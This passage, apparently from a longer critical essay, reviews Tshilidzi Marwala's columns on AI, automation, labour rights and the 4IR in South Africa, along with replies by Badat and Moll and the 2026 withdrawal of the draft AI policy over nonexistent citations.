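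Belling (2026) predicted in *Daily Maverick* in February that employment figures for the last quarter of 2026 would show office jobs falling at an accelerating rate. He works for a new party that wants a large public employment programme, so he has a political interest in the forecast. But the figures, due early in 2027, will be a sharper test because Belling gave a date and a number to check, which Marwala did not do in 2018.

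### From forecasts to workers' rights

In 2025 Marwala wrote about work mostly with the labour lawyer Letlhokwa George Mpedi, focusing more on the law than on predictions. In United Nations University's *Balancing Job Security and Collective Rights in an Increasingly Automated World*, a *Daily Maverick* column of 17 February, they quote a World Economic Forum forecast that 92 million jobs will be lost and 170 million created. They warn that the new jobs are not guaranteed and conclude that the future "is not predetermined".

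They also changed their view of who is at risk. In May they worried about "mid-skilled jobs", but in this column they call industries that depend on low-skilled labour, such as mining and farming, "particularly vulnerable". They don't explain why they no longer consider office workers the most at risk. The exposure studies fit the 2018 column better.

In *The invisible colleague*, which began the series on 20 January, Mpedi and Marwala (2025) discuss algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and judge people's work. They accept that it can raise output, but cite research linking it to stress and to less improvisation and teamwork. They want unions to negotiate how employers use the software and to insist that workers can find out how it makes decisions about them. In May 2026, the South African campaign group Just Share (2026) pointed out that a bill to amend the Labour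 Relations Act would give some collective rights to more workers but does not deal with algorithmic management.

A week later, in United Nations University's *Trade Unions Must Fight AI Fire with AI Fire*, Mpedi and Marwala argued that automation will make it harder for South African unions to reach the membership thresholds for organisational rights. A union needs enough members in a workplace to get access to it and to have subscriptions deducted from wages, and a majority to get every organisational right. Mpedi and Marwala proposed flexible thresholds that take account of contract, gig and part-time workers, and suggested that unions use chatbots to recruit members.

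The argument is partly mistaken, because the thresholds are percentages. A union with 600 members among 1,000 employees still has a majority if automation cuts both numbers by 90%. The real danger is that employers replace union members with contractors, whom the law may not count as employees. Counting contractors would help a union only if many of them joined. If few did, the larger workforce would make a majority harder to reach. They argue more convincingly in the job security column that automation weakens strikes, because stopping work puts little pressure on an employer whose machines keep running.

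On 12 February, in United Nations University's *Who Is Responsible for Workplace Injuries*, they asked who is responsible when AI injures a worker, a question Marwala had touched on in his 2024 column on precision. A robot may malfunction, or software may set an unsafe pace. They say the law does not make clear whether the employer or the developer is liable, and they suggest an "AI Liability Fund", an insurance pool paid for by companies that use automation.

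For ordinary employees, this gap is narrower than Mpedi and Marwala suggest. South Africa already has an employer-financed compensation fund, and employees injured at work can claim from it without proving fault. Labour Guide's *AI gone rogue* adds that the Occupational Health and Safety Act gives employers a duty of care. A new fund would be more useful to contractors and gig workers, who often fall outside these protections, but Mpedi and Marwala don't say whether it would cover them. They return to these workers in July. *Reimagining employment in the age of the fourth industrial revolution* (Mpedi and Marwala, 2025) calls for new legal definitions of "employee" and "workplace" but doesn't offer any.

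The columns' most specific proposals concern the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies, sometimes in 12-hour shifts for a few dollars a day. In *Digital Shadows*, a *Mail & Guardian* column of 12 June, Mpedi and Marwala (2025) call this digital forced labour. South Africa's constitution forbids forced labour, but many of the companies operate from abroad. US trade law can block goods made by forced labour but is poorly suited to datasets. They want a legal definition of digital work, compulsory checks by companies that buy it and a duty on AI developers to be transparent.

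The weak point is the term "forced labour". They define it as work done under coercion or threat, or without free and informed consent, then apply it to people who accept bad jobs out of poverty. Low pay alone doesn't meet that definition. Their stronger example is a platform that withholds a worker's earnings until the worker completes further tasks, however unreasonable. The rules they propose would be useful whether or not the work counts as forced labour.

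Two other columns present AI as part of the solution. In *Justice in the digital age*, published on 10 April, Mpedi and Marwala (2025) suggested that AI could help the state body for labour disputes, which handles more than 100,000 cases a year, by analysing past cases and recommending outcomes for a human to review. In March, in United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence, the Informal Economy and the Future of Social Security*, they proposed small pensions that informal workers could pay into by mobile phone. These workers usually have no pension or unemployment insurance because such schemes are designed for employees. The proposal makes paying easier, but it doesn't solve the problem they identify, that people without steady earnings have little to contribute.

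The columns also mention AI's threat to informal jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Latin American research that found informal workers much less exposed to AI than formal ones. If South Africa is similar, the greater danger to street traders may be that office workers lose their jobs and have less to spend.

In *Twin Disruptors at Work*, a United Nations University column from late May, Mpedi and Marwala argue that the state has a constitutional duty to help people who lose their jobs to AI or tariffs, for example through retraining. Yet much of the column is about power cuts, failing railways and ports, and economic growth of 0.7% a year. These problems probably explain far more of the 32.9% unemployment rate they quote than AI does.

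## What the columns ask of South Africa, and the objections

Marwala's earliest advice to the government on AI came years before the labour-law proposals of 2025, in *SA must connect to the fourth industrial revolution*, his *New Age* column of December 2017. He asks the government for a "robust strategy" on AI and the 4IR, like those the United States and China already had. He also asks universities to make their degrees multidisciplinary, so that psychology students learn some technology and mechanical engineers some social science.

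His second request, for mixed degrees, may still be a good idea, but his evidence for it is thin. He says Britain led the first two industrial revolutions and then fell behind because its degrees are too specialised, while the broader American curriculum produced Facebook and Twitter. But American companies also had more venture capital and a much larger home market. And Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web that both companies depend on, took a specialised British degree in physics.

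### The eight recommendations of 2020

Marwala's eight articles on the Presidential Commission ran from 28 February to 16 April 2020. He lists all the recommendations in the last one, the *Mail & Guardian*'s *Walk the talk* (2020):

1. develop people's skills for the 4IR
2. set up a national AI institute
3. create an Advanced Manufacturing Institute
4. build a national data centre
5. offer incentives for 4IR technologies and new industries
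6. review existing laws and policies, and write new ones where necessary
7. build 4IR infrastructure that connects with what already exists
8. create a council in the presidency to coordinate all this

*Building human capital for the fourth industrial revolution* (Marwala, 2020) divides the work on skills among government, business, unions and educators. Marwala cites the World Bank's human capital index, which estimates how productive a child born today will be compared with one who gets full schooling and good health. South Africa scored just over 0.4, level with Benin and Malawi, which are much poorer. He also says that South Africa expected to finish its AI strategy that year.

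Marwala's case for incentives rests on the car industry. *Incentivise the adoption of 4IR technologies, says Prof Marwala* (2020) reports that almost R27 billion a year goes to the industry, which supports 112,000 jobs. That is about R240,000 a year for each job. He treats the scheme as a success because exports reached a record, but doesn't ask whether the money would have created more jobs elsewhere. The car industry is also an awkward model for the tax breaks he wants for companies that adopt AI, 3D printing, gene editing or blockchain (the shared ledger technology behind Bitcoin). By his account, carmakers had to employ more South Africans in return for support, but some of these technologies may let companies employ fewer.

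Marwala's *SA must have a stake in AI technology* (2020), on the AI institute, begins with a digression. Russia had just put President Putin's daughter, Katerina Tikhonova, in charge of an AI institute, and her surname reminds him of the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Many problems in AI are "ill-posed", which here means that more than one answer fits the data. If all we know is that x + y = 2, then 1 and 1 fit, but so do 5 and −3. Tikhonov's method, called regularisation, adds a penalty for large numbers:

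minimise (x + y − 2)² + λ(x² + y²)

With a small positive λ, there is only one best answer, with x and y equal and just under 1. Marwala says AI models need this method to have a unique solution. It does give one in simple cases like this, but in neural networks quite different sets of internal numbers can perform equally well even with the penalty. None of this affects what a South African institute should do.

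His plan for the institute is more practical. It would be a joint venture with business, which he thinks has more capacity than the state, and would focus on applications in a few sectors instead of theory. He says Google and Microsoft already give code away, but warns that such code is not really free, because Huawei could no longer count on Google's Android software once the United States and China fell out. An institute that built only on foreign tools would run the same risk. South Africa can't develop everything itself, so a focus on local uses is probably still right, but he could have asked for some protection against losing access.

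The institute's partners he names include one at his own university, a data science chair in Pretoria, and the Deep Learning Indaba, a training network active in 33 African countries. He says that former students of his run the last two.

In *Review, amend or create policy and legislation enabling the 4IR*, which the *Mail & Guardian* published on 3 April 2020, Marwala says that AI "needs to be regulated" and gives two main examples. One is the racial bias of face recognition, which he says the law must correct. He had been less worried in 2017, when he welcomed electronic textbooks that use face recognition to monitor students. The other is the self-driving car. He asks who pays the speeding fine if nobody is driving, and who is responsible when the car kills a pedestrian, but leaves both questions open.

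His proposals are mostly about procedure. He wants ministries to review all their laws, legislators to learn enough science to update them, and no "lag" between regulation and the effects of technology. He also repeats his 2018 call to tax foreign platforms, and lists subjects that need attention, such as cybersecurity and data. The article identifies where laws are needed but not what they should contain. Even so, Marwala went further than the Commission. According to IT-Online, its recommendation on legislation singled out the acts on Sentech (a state broadcasting company), space affairs, disaster management and the weather service, none of which is about AI.

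Marwala wrote in the last article that the country could not carry out any of the recommendations without the council in the presidency. He also saw that money would be short, since the Reserve Bank expected the economy to shrink by as much as 6.1% that year.

### The Covid-19 column and Badat's reply

Six weeks later, with the country in lockdown, *Daily Maverick* published Marwala's *Covid-19 has forced us into the fast lane of the 4IR super-highway* (2020). He had come across a Facebook chat in which students asked where the 4IR was that their vice-chancellor had been "preaching about". One said Marwala talked about it as if it were a magic wand, and another called it overhyped. Marwala calls this pessimism. He describes "two camps", those who acknowledge the 4IR and those who dismiss it as buzzwords, and says the pandemic has proved the second wrong.

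Some of his examples involve AI. Programs were screening chest X-rays for the coronavirus, and one predicted with up to 80% accuracy which patients would develop acute respiratory disease. That figure means little on its own. If 20 in 100 patients develop the disease, a program that always predicts they won't is also right 80% of the time. Other examples are 3D-printed face shields, a drone for checking social distancing and phone-based contact tracing.

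He then turns to Microsoft Teams, WhatsApp, Slack and Trello, which weakens his argument because video calls and shared documents come from computers and the internet, which belong to the third revolution in Schwab's scheme. He mentions in passing that many students struggled to get devices and data, but he says only in the closing lines that the technologies have excluded people and that the country must overcome unequal access. For students stuck at home, unequal access was probably the main issue.

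Saleem Badat, a scholar of higher education who once ran Rhodes University, replied on 1 June in *The 4IR super-highway*. He objects that there are more than two camps, because many people accept that the technology is real but still have questions about it. The students, he argues, were doing the critical thinking that universities exist to encourage. He asks whether women, workers, the poor and refugees will benefit, or the rich and the middle classes as usual. The first three industrial revolutions did not create a just world, he writes, and he asks why we should expect the fourth to. He warns against using the pandemic to make changes permanent without open debate. He also criticises the Commission for its entirely technical terms of reference and for having no recognised scholar from the humanities or social sciences.

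Badat is right about the camps, and Marwala's own writing supports him. In *Walk the talk*, Marwala mentioned people with a "warranted fear" that the 4IR would widen inequality. By late May he no longer mentioned them, and the only opponents he described were those who thought the 4IR was empty talk. His closing lines answer part of Badat's question about who benefits, but people can have access to a technology without benefiting from it. A bank clerk with a phone and cheap data can still lose her job to software, as Marwala knew, having written columns about work. He would also find it hard to dismiss the complaint about the Commission, because in 2017 he had asked for engineers to study social science.

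Badat overstates his case when he says humans do not feature in Marwala's account, since the column discusses patients, students and people working from home. The injustice of earlier revolutions is also a weak reason for caution about this one, because they made most people richer and healthier in the long run, which matters a great deal in a poor country. But Badat doesn't reject the technology. He wants citizens to decide how to use it, though he says little about how they would decide.

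It is unclear whether Marwala ever replied to Badat directly. His closest known reply came in a dispute with Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, in the *South African Journal of Science*. Moll's *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'* (2023) traces the technologies that people associate with the 4IR back to the twentieth century, dating factory robots, for example, to 1961. He quotes the Covid-19 column's claim about a "confluence" of technologies and finds little evidence of one. Marwala's response, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution has arrived* (2023), grants that the technology may have evolved from the third revolution, but argues that its effects, especially during the pandemic, amount to a new one. He sorts opinion into three camps this time, which he admits is "quite simplistic", and does not mention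 Badat. Moll's rejoinder, *Scientific revolution, industrial revolution, technological revolution or revolutionary technology* (2023), agrees that the pandemic sped up the use of digital tools, but calls the claim that it accelerated a 4IR "simply ideology".

Moll has the better argument about the pandemic, because wider use of existing tools doesn't show that a new age has begun. His claim in the rejoinder that computers lack common sense is less convincing now. Not much of the policy advice depends on who is right, though, since fairness tests for face recognition, for example, are equally useful whichever industrial revolution the technology belongs to.

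### Speed and regulation

In March 2021 Marwala wrote about AI's political dangers with Bhaso Ndzendze, who teaches international relations at the University of Johannesburg. In *AI and emerging technologies are powerful tools* (Marwala and Ndzendze, 2021), they recall that the apartheid state used Polaroid's products to make the passbooks it forced on black South Africans. They argue that companies from China and the West now supply repressive governments in a similar way. Rulers who once feared coups now fear protests, and people who think the state is watching them are less likely to protest.

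They also point out that the number of free countries has fallen as AI has spread. This is weak evidence, because by their own account the decline had lasted 15 years, so it began well before the deep learning breakthrough of about 2012. But they claim only that technology has contributed to the decline.

Marwala and Ndzendze want common global standards and better civic education, and suggest that a country could hold a referendum on adopting some forms of advanced AI. The referendum proposal is close to Badat's demand that citizens decide. But Marwala and Ndzendze don't say which forms they mean, or how a national vote could control software that people can reach online from anywhere.

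*A brave new world needs brave new laws that address artificial intelligence* (Marwala and Mpedi, December 2022) called for updated legislation on self-driving cars, gene editing and face recognition. Marwala had used two of these examples in April 2020.

A year later, in his November 2023 column on acting too slowly, Marwala put more weight on the danger of delay, saying that lagging "is not an option". His best evidence is that 24 of the 38 doctoral graduates he had supervised in AI had left South Africa, as had 24 of his 46 master's graduates. Together they make up 57% of the total. The figures suggest that training more specialists won't be enough unless they have reasons to stay, so he asks for better jobs and research facilities. But the figures don't show how much slow adoption of AI harms the country, and he gives no estimate.

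Marwala tried to combine speed and caution in the Mapungubwe lecture six days later. In the published version, he repeats the warning about delay but adds that "we cannot simply forge ahead" without ethical rules. He describes the choice as an engineering problem of maximising the promise of AI while minimising its peril. Removing every option that another beats on one aim and at least matches on the other leaves the "Pareto frontier", where more promise always comes with more peril.

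Suppose policy A brings 5 units of benefit and 3 of harm, policy B brings 8 and 3, and policy C brings 9 and 6. B is clearly better than A. The choice between B and C depends on how much weight one gives to harm, and Marwala says this takes human judgement.

Some regulation can also speed up the adoption of AI. For example, a clear rule on who is liable when a medical AI fails would protect patients and might make hospitals more willing to buy one. South Africa has so few rules on AI that it could probably add several that have both benefits.

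The two demands conflict when a useful system is ready before the rules are. A hospital without a radiologist could start using an X-ray program now or wait for a regulator to check it, and people could die as a result of either decision. Marwala wants no lag between law and technology, but this avoids the choice, because parliaments are nearly always slower than software companies. Someone has to decide which uses should wait. A common approach is to sort them by risk, so that a medical system needs approval but a writing assistant does not. Marwala moved in this direction in 2024, when he asked for compulsory confidence levels in critical uses. In the 2023 lecture, however, he says only that finding the balance is a continuous struggle, and does not say how much weight each demand should get.

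In *The Algorithmic Thirst*, published in May 2025, Marwala (2025) also considers the environment. He writes that AI's promise "will not be fulfilled through speed alone" and asks for foresight in managing the water and energy that computing needs. Five years earlier, in his seventh article on the Commission, he had presented technology as a way to help produce electricity and get rid of pit latrines, according to the *Mail & Guardian*'s summary. Technology can help produce electricity and also consume it, but a country short of power may have to choose between supplying data centres and supplying other users.

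### What became of the advice

The government published the Commission's report in October 2020. Twenty months later, Steyn (2022) wrote in the *Business Day* article *SA lags several African countries on AI policy* that the government had implemented none of the recommendations.

Marwala reported that by November 2023 South Africa had established the national AI institute he had recommended. It was hosted jointly by the Tshwane University of Technology and the University of Johannesburg, which he had led until earlier that year. He doesn't say what the institute had achieved. He also counts high-performance computing among the country's successes, but dates the main centre to 2007, long before the Commission existed.

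The wording of his recommendations also changed. In 2020, he presented training legislators as a step towards better laws. In the 2023 list, the entire recommendation on law was "Educate lawmakers on AI". The recommendation for a council in the presidency became "Develop implementation capacity", and he didn't mention the council among the achievements, although he had once called it essential.

The national strategy has fared worst. The Cabinet approved a draft AI policy in spring 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the news site News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government's news agency, SAnews, quotes him as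 saying that this was "not a mere technical issue". Six months earlier, Marwala had told readers to check chatbots' answers.

The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported that Malatsi promised in September to have a new draft by March 2027. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in November the officials rewriting the policy told members of Parliament they had no mandate to brief them. The committee was considering a proposal for a separate AI Act. On 1 December Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, still described the reset as an opportunity.

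*South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the public will be able to comment only after the new draft has gone to the Cabinet. The comment period will come about nine years after Marwala called in *The New Age* for a strategy.
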